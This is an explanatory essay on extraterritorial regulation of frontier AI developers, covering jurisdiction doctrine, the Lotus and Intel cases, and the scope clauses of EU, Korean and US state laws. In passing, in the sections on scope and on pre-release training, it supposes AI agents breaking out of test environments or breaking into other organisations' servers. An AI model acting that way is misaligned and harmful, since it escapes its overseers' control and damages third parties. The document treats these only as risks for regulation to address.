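# How a State Can Regulate Frontier AI Companies Beyond Its Borders

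## What it means to regulate an AI company in another country

Extraterritorial regulation is the application of one state's law to people, property or conduct in another. States have long practised it in competition law, finance and criminal law. The American Society of Comparative Law's *Extraterritoriality in Comparative Perspective* (2025) describes it as pervasive, though lawyers still argue about its place in the international order. Frontier AI developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, are a new target for it. For most of them, the home state, meaning the state of incorporation or main operations, is the United States or China, but their customers are nearly everywhere. A government elsewhere that wants to regulate them (the regulating state) has to do so from outside the home state.

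A country's hospitals, banks and schools may use a frontier model every day even though its developer is a Delaware corporation with engineers in San Francisco and computers in Texas. If the model gives dangerous medical advice, the harm falls on patients in the user's country, but nearly everything an inspector would want to see is in the United States. The company may have no office in the user's country. Even if it doesn't sell the model there, someone in a third country can use it against targets across the border. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may never learn who its users are.

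### Making rules, hearing cases, compelling compliance

International law divides a state's authority into three kinds, which Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* defines. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for given people, property or conduct, as when a parliament orders every developer with local users to report serious incidents. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law, generally through courts, as when a court hears a resident's claim for damages against the developer. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance, generally through the police, as when officials search a data centre or arrest an executive.

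A state's authority to prescribe, or make rules, reaches much further than its authority to enforce them, because one state's rule doesn't stop another state from making its own. Two states can both have rules for the same training run, and customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding, gives neither priority. By contrast, an inspector sent to a foreign data centre exercises a power that belongs to the state where the data centre is. The international lawyer Cedric Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, describes enforcement abroad without that state's consent as in principle outright prohibited.

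Adjudication falls between making rules and enforcing them. States seldom protest when a foreign court hears a case that has little connection to its country. Instead, they refuse to recognise the judgment. A resident who wins damages against a developer with no local assets may therefore find that courts in the developer's home state will not recognise the award.

Some states, mostly Western ones, order internet companies to hand over data from servers abroad, even where the company only offers services in their territory. The state thus obtains what a search abroad would have given it, without sending an official across a border. Ryngaert considers the legality of such orders unsettled and expects much to depend on their scope and safeguards. This matters a good deal for AI because training logs and test results are data that states could demand in this way.

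According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments can control AI models in use, a domestic regulator has direct authority over the deployers, users and licensees inside its territory, but none of its controls binds a foreign provider that does not sell there. A drafter will usually find a lawful basis for a rule, but it is harder to find something the company values, such as customers, assets or staff, that the state can reach to enforce it.

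### The grounds for a rule about conduct abroad

A state needs a link to the conduct abroad that it regulates. The *Restatement (Fourth)*, an influential summary of American foreign relations law, requires this link to be a "genuine connection." In practice, states recognize a handful of grounds for such a connection, and four of them matter for AI.

Territory is the least disputed basis for jurisdiction. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains that the EU's AI Act applies to every general-purpose AI model (the Act's term for a model able to perform a wide range of tasks) that a provider places on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. California also goes by the user's location rather than the company's place of registration. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), one of its statutes covers AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more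 than a million monthly users. It is less clear how slight a territorial link can be and still justify jurisdiction. American courts have accepted an email's passage through a US server, which Ryngaert finds problematic because the sender could hardly foresee it. A state that claimed jurisdiction over a developer merely because its traffic crossed a local data centre would face the same objection.

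Nationality lets a state govern its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The United Kingdom could use it to set rules for what Google DeepMind's London company does on computers overseas. Nationality is most useful to a company's home state, since a state trying to regulate a foreign company can't claim that company as its own. In its sanctions rules, the United States has stretched nationality to cover foreign subsidiaries under American control, and it has continued to do so despite other states' protests.

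The effects doctrine allows a state to regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. American courts apply the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, to foreign conduct that was meant to have such an effect and did. European authorities have also relied on the doctrine in antitrust cases against Google, Apple and others. However, Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, finds no universal agreement on exactly what the doctrine covers. An AI law would rely on the doctrine if it covered a developer that had no local customers but whose model shut down the country's hospitals when a foreign user ran it. The EU's AI Act comes close to this by covering systems outside the EU whose output people use inside it. For example, a European firm cannot escape the Act by having a foreign recruiter run the AI system abroad.

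If a state regulates foreign companies based on the effects of their conduct within its territory, those companies may not have fair warning that its laws apply to them. Someone who puts material online cannot know every law in the world, and a developer can argue the same about the laws of countries it never served. Lawmakers address this by narrowing which effects count. EU rules on derivatives, for instance, require a direct, substantial and foreseeable effect within the Union.

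The last of the four, the protective principle, lets a state regulate foreign acts against its security or a few other vital interests, even before any harm reaches its territory. Espionage and counterfeiting are the classic cases. A government could invoke it to forbid a foreign developer from supplying a hostile group with a model for attacking military networks. But international law largely leaves each state to define its own security. Ryngaert points to the 2020 Hong Kong security law, which, read literally, may cover foreigners abroad who criticise China's policy in Hong Kong. A frontier AI law that cites "national security" without naming the threat will be distrusted for the same reason.

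Two other grounds for jurisdiction are of little use for regulating foreign AI companies. Passive personality jurisdiction depends on the victim's nationality, and states seldom use it outside criminal law. Universal jurisdiction is for crimes such as piracy and genocide.

A state's domestic law often limits its reach more tightly than international law does. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only domestically unless it clearly indicates otherwise. Without that indication, they ask whether the conduct relevant to the statute's focus took place in the United States. Where courts follow a similar presumption, a legislature that wants to cover foreign training runs should write that into the statute.

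### What the Lotus judgment settled

Much of the argument about how far a state may legislate goes back to 2 August 1926, when the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt*. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court convicted him. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey had to cite a rule permitting the prosecution, and Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

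In 1927 the Court found for Turkey, on its president's casting vote. It held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule permits it. But it also held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws and hold court proceedings at home over events abroad, subject only to specific prohibitions. The judges also reasoned that the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which the law treats like Turkish territory, so Turkey could treat the offence as committed on its own territory. This reasoning is close to the modern effects doctrine.

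The *Lotus* ban on enforcement abroad still stands, and Kamminga calls it uncontroversial. But in his reading, state practice does not support the judgment's broader view that a state may legislate for anything abroad that no rule forbids, and a state must show a sufficient connection to what it regulates. Ryngaert likewise finds that practice follows *Lotus* less closely than it follows a 1935 Harvard draft convention, which requires a state to have a positive ground for jurisdiction. A government that defends an AI law with *Lotus* alone therefore relies on the weakest part of the judgment.

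The retreat from *Lotus* has changed less than one might expect, though, because the accepted grounds for jurisdiction are broad and states rarely invoke the "genuine connection" requirement against one another. An American treatise of 1987 held that international law required states to weigh their interests against those of other states before regulating, but its successor dropped the claim because state practice did not support it. So a foreign government that dislikes an AI law is more likely to respond with diplomatic or economic pressure than with a winning legal case.

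### Territorial extension, and whether the label settles anything

Many laws with consequences abroad do not look extraterritorial. Joanne Scott, a scholar of EU law, distinguishes extraterritorial law, which puts duties on people who have no relevant link with the territory, from territorial extension. Under territorial extension, a local link such as a sale triggers the rule, but whether the company complies depends partly on what it does abroad. A law that forbade anyone in the world to train a large model without a local licence would be extraterritorial, while a law that allowed the sale of a model only if its developer had tested it for dangerous abilities during training would be territorial extension, even if all the testing took place in California.

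Some laws fall between the two. The main examples in Scott's *The new EU “extraterritoriality”* (2014) come from financial regulation, where new triggers make EU law apply to conduct abroad, and it is unclear whether this fits the territorial principle. Such laws usually also contain "safety valves", provisions meant to prevent overreach and help states cooperate. Scott argues that these provisions should count in judging whether the law is legal. An AI law could include a safety valve by exempting developers that already meet equivalent rules at home.

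The best-known dispute over territorial extension concerned aircraft. A 2008 EU directive made airlines surrender emission allowances for the whole of each flight into or out of a European airport, including the miles outside European airspace. American airlines sued, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive in 2011 because it applied only to aircraft that were physically in a member state. But foreign governments had protested strongly, and the EU suspended the measure pending negotiations at the International Civil Aviation Organization. A market rule for AI has the same structure. It applies when a model is released in Europe, as the directive applied when a plane landed there, and it can cover a training run in Texas, as the directive covered miles flown over the Atlantic.

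Ryngaert (2015), in *Whither Territoriality*, uses this case to question whether calling a rule "territorial" is any evidence that it is legitimate. An airline can in theory stop flying to Europe, but it can hardly afford to. Territory once shielded states from interference, but the strictest regulator with a large market can use it to export law, displacing the law of states with an equal or stronger connection to the matter while describing its own rule as domestic.

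Ryngaert suggests that such laws may be justified where multilateral negotiation has failed, because a state with even a weak territorial link may be acting for everyone. He adds that the state can make its law less intrusive by deferring to foreign law. The EU's Timber Regulation, for example, defines illegal timber by the law of the country where the tree grew. A similar AI law would make compliance with the safety law of the company's home state a condition of sale. But as Ryngaert recognizes, the home state can repeal its law, which would leave nothing to enforce.

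Other scholars are less forgiving. *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, a 2024 article in the *American Journal of International Law*, treats self-determination as a limit on making laws for other people's territory. Marzal (2023), in *The Territorial Reach of European Union Law*, criticises scholars who favour extending EU norms widely in the name of global values, and argues that the EU should be understood as a bounded community. For frontier AI, Ryngaert's defence seems strongest for rules that address dangers every country shares, such as AI help with biological weapons. It is much weaker for rules on what a chatbot may say about politics, where countries want different things. Putting both kinds of rule in one statute makes the first kind harder to defend.

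### The range of means, from command to example

A regulating state has several ways to influence a foreign developer, and they differ in how much authority it has to claim.

The boldest approach is a direct rule for foreign entities, which binds any developer that meets the statutory definition, whether or not it sells in the country. Such a rule creates friction with the developer's home state, and the regulating state may lose face if the developer ignores it. To enforce the rule, the regulating state needs either company assets within its reach or help from the home state's authorities.

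Market-access conditions are less demanding. They require a developer to meet a requirement before or while it offers its product in the country. They work only if the market is worth more to the company than the cost of complying, and if the company leaves, users lose the product. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that developers may leave the UK market if the UK requires things they do not already do. Companies can also stay and evade the rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company could process copyrighted works outside the EU and exploit doubt about whether EU copyright law applies abroad, while the resulting model still affects the EU market. The state then has to decide whether to tolerate the evasion or extend its rule across the border. *AI regulation* models this sequence as a game between governments and companies.

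A state that hosts a step in the production chain can control supply by requiring a licence to export advanced chips or the models themselves. This reduces its exports and risks retaliation. The state also needs to have something that developers cannot readily get elsewhere, and few states do.

A state can also rely on a foreign regulator, usually the one in the company's home state, and accept that regulator's tests or supervision in place of its own. This saves money and avoids duplicate demands on the company, but the state gives up independent control. It also needs the foreign regulator to be competent, willing to share its findings and likely to last.

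A state can use market pressure without claiming authority over conduct abroad. It regulates its own market, and companies apply the same rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than two. This is half of what people call the Brussels effect. The state can't control whether its rules spread this way, and it needs a large market and a product that is expensive to split by country. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media.

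The last method is to set an example by writing a law that other states choose to copy. This takes years, and the state has no power over the result, which depends on legislatures elsewhere wanting the same thing. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports few imitators of the AI Act, with Canada and Brazil the closest and neither certain to follow through. A narrower requirement, that developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, has spread more successfully. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on it across several US states and international approaches.

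These means are easy to confuse because writers use "Brussels effect" for several of them. According to AI World's summary, Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* separates four: direct extraterritorial application, voluntary adoption by companies, imitation by legislatures and incorporation into international standards. A minister who promises a "Brussels effect" may therefore mean a legal duty on foreign companies or merely a hope that they will find it convenient to comply.

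The United Kingdom received advice on a similar range of means in December 2024, while its government was preparing a bill on the most powerful models. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) drew on a meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where experts considered six core means of international regulation. The executive summary does not list them, so they may differ from the six described here.

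They argued that the bill had to cover foreign companies but should claim no more power abroad than it needed. They thought direct regulation was probably necessary, but that domestic rules with effects overseas could achieve much of the bill's purpose. These rules could influence companies through a "London Effect" and set good practice for others to follow, and neither need raise hard questions of extraterritoriality. Where foreign authorities could give credible assurances about safety, Britain should rely on them but keep a power to act directly in emergencies, limited by a clause on "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects". They also expected Britain to gain economically, because its advantage lay in specialised AI and in applying models. Rules for frontier AI would therefore burden large international developers and spare domestic start-ups.

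The argument for restraint fits the law well, since Britain could enforce almost all of its proposals at home. Its weak point is that it relies on other states. Caputo and colleagues envisage an international system of evaluators and regulators that vouch for safety across borders, which they concede no single state can build. Their case for acting quickly is also out of date. They described the field as relatively empty and said Britain could take the lead, but California and New York have since passed frontier AI laws, while the British government was still only "exploring" narrower measures in September 2026 (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

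## Choosing which foreign developers the law covers

Any law that binds foreign developers needs a scope clause, which defines the companies and models the law covers. For a developer based elsewhere, the clause must specify a link between the company and the regulating state, such as a sale to a local customer. Drafters should settle the scope first, because the law's duties apply only to the companies it covers.

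Most frontier AI laws also have a size test, which confines the duties to a few large developers. The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to how dangerous the model may be, but it does not show why a particular country or state should be the one to regulate it. California's statute has a size test but does not require any link to the state.

### The links that existing laws use

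Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act contains two links to the Union that matter for foreign developers. One, in point (a), is placing a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, which means making it available there for the first time. A company can be a provider whether it does this "for payment or free of charge". A recital to the Act mentions programming interfaces and direct downloads as ways of placing a model on the market.

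Point (c) covers foreign providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system) "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". It applies to systems and does not mention models. In the Act, a model is the trained component and a system is the product built around it, such as a recruitment tool. The Act's duties for frontier developers apply to general-purpose models. A foreign company whose system writes reports for European clients may therefore have duties for the system under point (c), but point (c) alone does not impose the duties for the underlying model.

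South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers acts abroad if they "affect the domestic market or users in the Republic of Korea", as translated in FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?* This wording does not require the effect to be large, harmful or foreseeable. The Act's duties fall on any "AI business operator", which IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* defines as an entity engaged in business related to the AI industry. People and firms that only receive AI products or services are "users", whom the Act does not regulate, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.

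Korea then reserves its heavier duties for larger systems. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the science ministry classes a system as "high-performance AI", which carries added safety obligations, if its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations. These are the elementary calculations a computer performs in training.

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same numerical threshold to decide which developers their laws cover. California's SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained or begun to train a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (definitions reprinted by Counsel Stack). A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The statute does not specifically address activity within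 California (DLA Piper 2025). Read literally, it covers any Shanghai developer that meets the compute threshold, even one that has never had a Californian customer. The omission matters less in practice than it would elsewhere, since several of the largest developers have their headquarters in the state.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". This condition applies to the model, so a developer with no office in New York falls under the act once it makes its model available to a customer there.

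The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses similar words, but only in its disclosure requirement. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois. The act's other duties, such as reporting serious incidents, are not limited to developers active in Illinois. On a literal reading, a developer with no connection to the state must report incidents to its emergency management agency but need not file a disclosure statement there. A court could read the Illinois limit into the other duties, or it could infer from the limit's presence in one section that legislators left it out of the others on purpose. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, so no court has yet had to decide.

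### A clause that depends on effects alone

The broadest option is to cover any developer whose model could do serious damage in the country, regardless of the developer's sales, size or local activity. Caputo and colleagues proposed a backstop of this kind for Britain's bill, covering any company whose AI could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" in Britain. This wording is close to the effects doctrine in competition law, which courts have had decades to interpret.

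The leading European precedent is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017). The European Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion for trying to shut its rival AMD out of the market for x86 processors, a common type of chip in personal computers. Intel gave computer makers rebates if they bought all or nearly all of these chips from it, and paid some of them to delay or cancel products that used AMD's. One of the computer makers was Lenovo, a Chinese company, and part of the case concerned chips for delivery in China. Intel argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction over the Lenovo agreements because Intel had not carried them out in Europe and had sold Lenovo nothing there.

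The Court rejected this argument. It held that EU competition law applies to conduct abroad if the conduct will foreseeably have "an immediate and substantial effect" in the Union. Competition Bulletin's *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017) notes that the EU's highest court had not recognised this test before, though the General Court had. Intel won its appeal because the General Court had not properly assessed whether the rebates could exclude an equally efficient competitor, but the ruling on jurisdiction stands.

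The Court read each part of the test generously:

- **Foreseeable.** The Commission had only to show the "probable effects" of the conduct. For computers whose launch Intel had paid to delay, it was enough that the maker planned to sell them in a sales region that included Europe. Intel suggested that they might all have gone to other parts of the region, and the judges dismissed this as speculation.
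- **Immediate.** Lenovo stood between Intel and the European buyer, but this did not break the chain. The agreements were part of a strategy to keep every Lenovo notebook with an AMD chip off the market, in Europe as elsewhere.
- **Substantial.** Intel said that the Chinese agreements had a negligible effect in Europe. The Court looked at Intel's conduct as a whole, because judging each agreement separately would let the parts of one plan escape EU law.

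Intel objected that such a test would lead to conflict between competition authorities and expose companies to double punishment. Advocate General Wahl, the Court's adviser, had warned that a loose effects test could bring almost any conduct, however remote from the EU, under the Commission's jurisdiction.

The precedent helps a drafter of AI law less than the similar wording suggests. Frontier AI laws are largely meant to prevent unlikely disasters. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone start an epidemic, a government has good reason to regulate it, but the epidemic is not a "probable effect" of its release. Caputo and colleagues write "could have", which covers unlikely disasters but goes beyond what the Court approved in Intel. A drafter could avoid this problem by using New York's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a "foreseeable and material risk"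 that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under that definition, the risk must be foreseeable, but the harm does not have to be probable.

Immediacy is a harder problem. Lenovo did what Intel paid it to do, whereas a criminal who uses a model to attack a British hospital is probably breaking the developer's terms of use. The Intel judgment does not settle whether a developer is responsible for a stranger's decision. The British wording leaves out "immediate", which avoids the difficulty but removes a limit that protected companies with only a distant connection. A drafter could replace that limit with a requirement that the developer knew, or should have known from its own tests, that the model could do this kind of damage.

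The judgment is more helpful on substantiality. Many small frauds committed with one model could together count as a substantial effect if the statute treats the model's release as the conduct. Otherwise, a developer can argue that thousands of unrelated people committed the frauds, with no common plan like the one in Intel's case.

Safety laws also differ from competition law in timing. A competition authority usually investigates what a company has already done, but a safety law imposes duties before release, so a developer has to know in advance whether the law applies to it. Under a clause based only on effects, the developer has to guess. The regulator could prevent this by naming the developers it considers covered, with duties that begin when they are notified, much as British cyber-security legislation allows for critical suppliers. However, the duties would then start later, and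 a regulator can only name a developer whose model it knows about.

### Four developers under six clauses

The choice of link can change which foreign developers a law covers, as four imaginary developers show. Each has trained its model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. None has offices, staff or computers in the place that wants to regulate it.

- An American company sells access to its model through an interface. Customers send requests over the internet, and computers in the United States answer them.
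- A Chinese company publishes the weights of its model, and local firms download them and run the model on their own machines.
- Another company uses its model only internally, to write code and design the next model.
- The last one refuses customers from the regulating country. Its customers elsewhere run agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and some of these agents log in to servers inside the country.

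For the three American rows in the table, "the country" means the US state in question.

| Scope clause | Sold through an interface | Open weights, downloaded locally | Used only inside the developer | Withheld, but its agents reach local systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: model on the market, or system's output used in the Union | Covered | Covered if the developer made it available in the Union | Mostly missed | Doubtful, and only as a system |
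| South Korea: effect on the market or users | Covered | Covered | Missed unless the use affects the Korean market | Covered if the damage counts as an effect on the market |
| California: size only | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New York: size and in-state activity | Covered | Covered | Missed | Depends on what "operating" means |
| Illinois: size, plus in-state activity for registration | Covered, must register | Covered, probably must register | Covered, need not register | Covered, registration doubtful |
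| Effects alone | Covered if serious harm is foreseeable | Covered if serious harm is foreseeable | Covered only if harm could spread outside the company | Covered if serious harm is foreseeable |

Every existing clause covers a company that sells through an interface, except that the effects-only clause would leave out a popular model with no dangerous abilities. A government that also wants rules on ordinary consumer harms would need something else to address them.

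For the open-weight developer, the clauses are likely to work less well in practice than on paper. The EU Act's exclusion for many systems under free and open-source licences does not mention models, so a Chinese developer cannot use it to escape the duties for its model. It might argue instead that it never offered the model in the Union, for example because its licence forbids use there. New York's clause is hard to avoid in this way because "deploy" includes making a model available for copying, and a model also has the required link if it is "operating" in the state, whoever runs it. If one firm in Buffalo downloads the model, a developer in Hangzhou could come under New York law without knowing it. The fair-warning objection to the effects doctrine applies here too.

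It helps if the law also covers someone inside the country. The EU Act applies to deployers in the Union, so it covers a European firm that runs the Chinese model as part of a system. In Korea, a firm that builds a service on the model may count as an AI business operator, but the law does not cover a firm that only uses AI products.

A clause that depends on customers does not cover a model the developer uses only internally. The EU Act also exempts research and development before release, but it covers a system that a company supplies "for own use in the Union". New York's clause covers models operating partly in the state. A developer could therefore fall under one of these laws if its staff in Paris or Manhattan used an internal model, and could avoid both by restricting the model to staff elsewhere. California and Illinois cover internal models because their definitions depend on training,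 whether or not the company releases the model.

The EU, Korean and New York laws each leave it unclear whether they cover a withheld model whose agent acts on a computer in their territory. If an agent breaks into a German hospital's server, the hospital is not obviously "using" the agent's output, so point (c) of the EU clause may not apply. The hospital could reply that the Act's definition of an AI system includes outputs that influence "virtual environments". Even if that argument succeeded, the developer would have duties only for the system, not for the model. In Korea, a hospital attacked by an agent is not a "user" under the statute, because it received no AI product or service, and the regulator would have to show an effect on the domestic market. In New York, coverage depends on whether a model in Texas is "operating in part" in the state when its agent works on a server in Albany,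 and the act does not define "operate", though it does define "deploy".

No single link works well for all four companies, and California's clause covers them all only because it requires no link. A drafter would do better with two provisions. The first would apply the ordinary duties to developers that make a model available in the country, whether they sell it or give it away. The second, limited to a few named catastrophic harms, would cover developers with no local users and require much less of them, perhaps only that they report a serious incident and help stop it. This resembles the backstop that Caputo and colleagues proposed. The second provision would be difficult to enforce against a company with nothing in the country, which is a reason to keep its requirements few and easy to meet.

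### The extra limit on American states

American states face a constitutional limit that national governments do not. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states and with foreign countries. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against commerce from elsewhere or burden it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

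For years, companies argued that it also forbade almost any state law whose practical effect was to control business in other states. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very cramped pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the cost of compliance fell mainly on farmers outside California. The justices agreed that this effect alone did not invalidate the law. They split over whether the law's burden on trade outweighed its benefit, and the producers lost five to four.

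A law that makes safety testing a condition of selling an AI model in a state has the same form as the pork law, and *Ross* makes it much easier to defend. A court could still strike it down if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, because six of the nine justices kept the older balancing test. The Court also distinguished an earlier case about an Illinois takeover law that would have regulated deals between people with no connection to Illinois. That distinction is a risk for California's SB 53 and most of the new Illinois act, because neither requires a connection to the state. New York's clause is safer. A Chinese developer could also argue that a state law interferes with the federal government's ability to speak for the whole country in foreign trade, and courts are stricter with laws that do.

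xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a version of this challenge in April 2026, when it sued to block Colorado's AI Act. That act deals with discrimination by AI systems and not with catastrophic risk, but its reach is similar to Korea's. As JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports, xAI argues that the law applies whenever an AI system affects a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction takes place, and so regulates transactions entirely outside the state. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* adds that the company stresses its lack of any Colorado office and its base in California.

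After *Ross*, xAI is unlikely to win merely by showing that the law changes how it builds products in California. It has a better argument about cases whose only connection to Colorado is that the person lives there, such as a Coloradan who applies for a job in Texas with a Texas employer that uses AI to screen applicants. A clause covering AI systems offered or used in Colorado would leave xAI much less to challenge.

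The court may never rule on this point, because xAI also relies on free speech, vagueness and equal protection, and the case could be decided on any of these. The US Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April, but it based its own complaint on equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Colorado's lawmakers had advanced a narrower version of the act, which was then awaiting the governor's decision. xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images does not raise the commerce argument. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only a First Amendment claim, and the court refused a preliminary injunction in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue.

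### Signs of a badly drawn clause

A clause is too broad if it covers companies with no real link to the state. Before the law passes, a drafter can check for this by asking what a company that meets the full definition could do to avoid being covered. Under the EU's point (a), the company could decline to offer its model in Europe, but under California's definition it would have to train a smaller model or none at all, even if it had never dealt with California. After the law passes, the problem becomes clear when officials issue guidance promising not to apply the clause to whole groups of companies it plainly covers, or when foreign governments object on behalf of companies the regulator had never heard of.

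Dangerous developers that the clause leaves out are harder to notice, because they file nothing. The clause usually misses them because it relies on a measure that once tracked danger but no longer does. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI call this the "governance misspecification problem". Training compute is a likely example. New York's original act also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a frontier model to train a smaller one, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The amended act dropped this test. A distilled model can keep some of the larger model's dangerous abilities while its own training stays below 10²⁶ operations, and its developer would then have no obligations under the act.

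The revenue test in all three American laws uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a new company with billions from investors but no sales is not a "large" developer, however powerful its model. A laboratory owned by a big conglomerate does count as large, because the laws include affiliates' revenue. New York and Illinois also define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation, which seems to leave out a laboratory run directly by a foreign government.

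Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Each year, officials could compare it with the models that hospitals, banks and software firms in the state use. If the developer of a widely used model isn't on the list, either the company is breaking the law or the law's definition doesn't cover it. This comparison won't find a model withheld from release, since it has no local users. Officials may first learn of such a model from an attack on a local system, and then find that the developer had no duty to report it.

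## Reaching training and testing done abroad

A rule that applies only when a model is sold takes effect late. By the time a developer offers a model to its first customer in another country, it has trained the model, tested it and often used it internally for weeks or months, usually in its home state. Some of the gravest risks arise in that period. A thief could copy the trained weights, or an AI agent could break out of the computers on which the company is testing it. Internal use, known as internal deployment, can continue indefinitely, so a company that gains more from keeping a powerful model to itself than from selling it may never come under a rule about sales.

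A state can't inspect a foreign data centre without consent, so it has to attach its rule to something within its own territory, usually the sale, and make the rule cover the training and testing done before the sale.

### Ways to reach back from a sale

The most direct way to regulate training and testing abroad is territorial extension, in which the state makes market entry depend on how the company built the model and tested it at set points during training. The state can enforce this by keeping the model off its market, but that does nothing about an accident that happened during training. The regulator also depends on the company's records, so the law has to specify in advance which ones the company must keep. If every test result on file dates from the two weeks before release, the company has probably treated the rule as a formality.

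A state can also impose duties for a model's whole life once the company sells any version of it. The drafter can attach these duties to the model or to the company. Suppose a developer sells its fourth model in the country while it trains a fifth. A duty attached to the fourth model covers later changes to that model but not the fifth, while a duty attached to the company covers both, and the company risks losing its existing sales if it ignores the rule. The company's home state will object that a few sales have given a foreign regulator a say over all of the company's research. The company might also move its research into a separate affiliate, which is a reason to cover affiliates, as the American statutes do when they count revenue.

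The lightest option is to require companies to report on their internal use of models. California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. This places little burden on the company and doesn't restrict its research, but officials see only a summary of the company's own assessment. The statute also counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, so a company might not have to report an agent that broke into another firm's servers but hurt nobody. California can at least question developers based there, but a foreign government that imposed the same duty would have to rely on the company's wish to keep selling in its market.

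### What the EU requires before release

The EU's AI Act uses parts of all of these for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. PPC Land explains that Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of the provider expecting it to. The Commission should therefore hear of a large model while the company is still training it.

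Article 55 contains the main safety duties. Providers must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the model's "development", sale or use. The word "development" is the best support in the Act for the view that its duties begin before release.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run", the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that any later development by the same provider, before or after release, is part of the same model's life. A company therefore can't escape its duties by training a released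 model further and renaming it. However, the guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the AI Act, and the EU's courts may read it differently.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, gives the details. It asks signatories to manage risk during development, "before and after a model has been placed on the market". Each signatory writes a safety framework that takes into account the models it is developing, selling or using, so the framework covers internal models too. The signatory chooses trigger points, such as an amount of training compute or wider access for staff, at which it will run quick evaluations. It must complete a full risk assessment before release.

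| Stage | What the provider has to do | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training, once the provider expects to pass 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission within two weeks | Article 52 |
| Development | Run quick evaluations at the chosen trigger points and reduce the risks they reveal | Code, building on Article 55 |
| Shortly before release | Confirm the framework at least two weeks ahead, finish a full risk assessment and send the AI Office a report on the model | Code |
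| After release | Monitor the model, report serious incidents and review the framework at least once a year | Article 55 and code |
| Internal use of a model the company never releases | Take the model into account in the framework | Code only; the Act is unclear |

Two features of the code are worth copying. A company must review its framework early if a serious incident or near miss, whether with its own model or a rival's similar one, suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The code's drafters also concluded that companies need a system for keeping records before an incident happens, because the records leading up to one are often scattered and may have been lost or overwritten by the time the company learns of it. Those records may be the only evidence available to a regulator on another continent.

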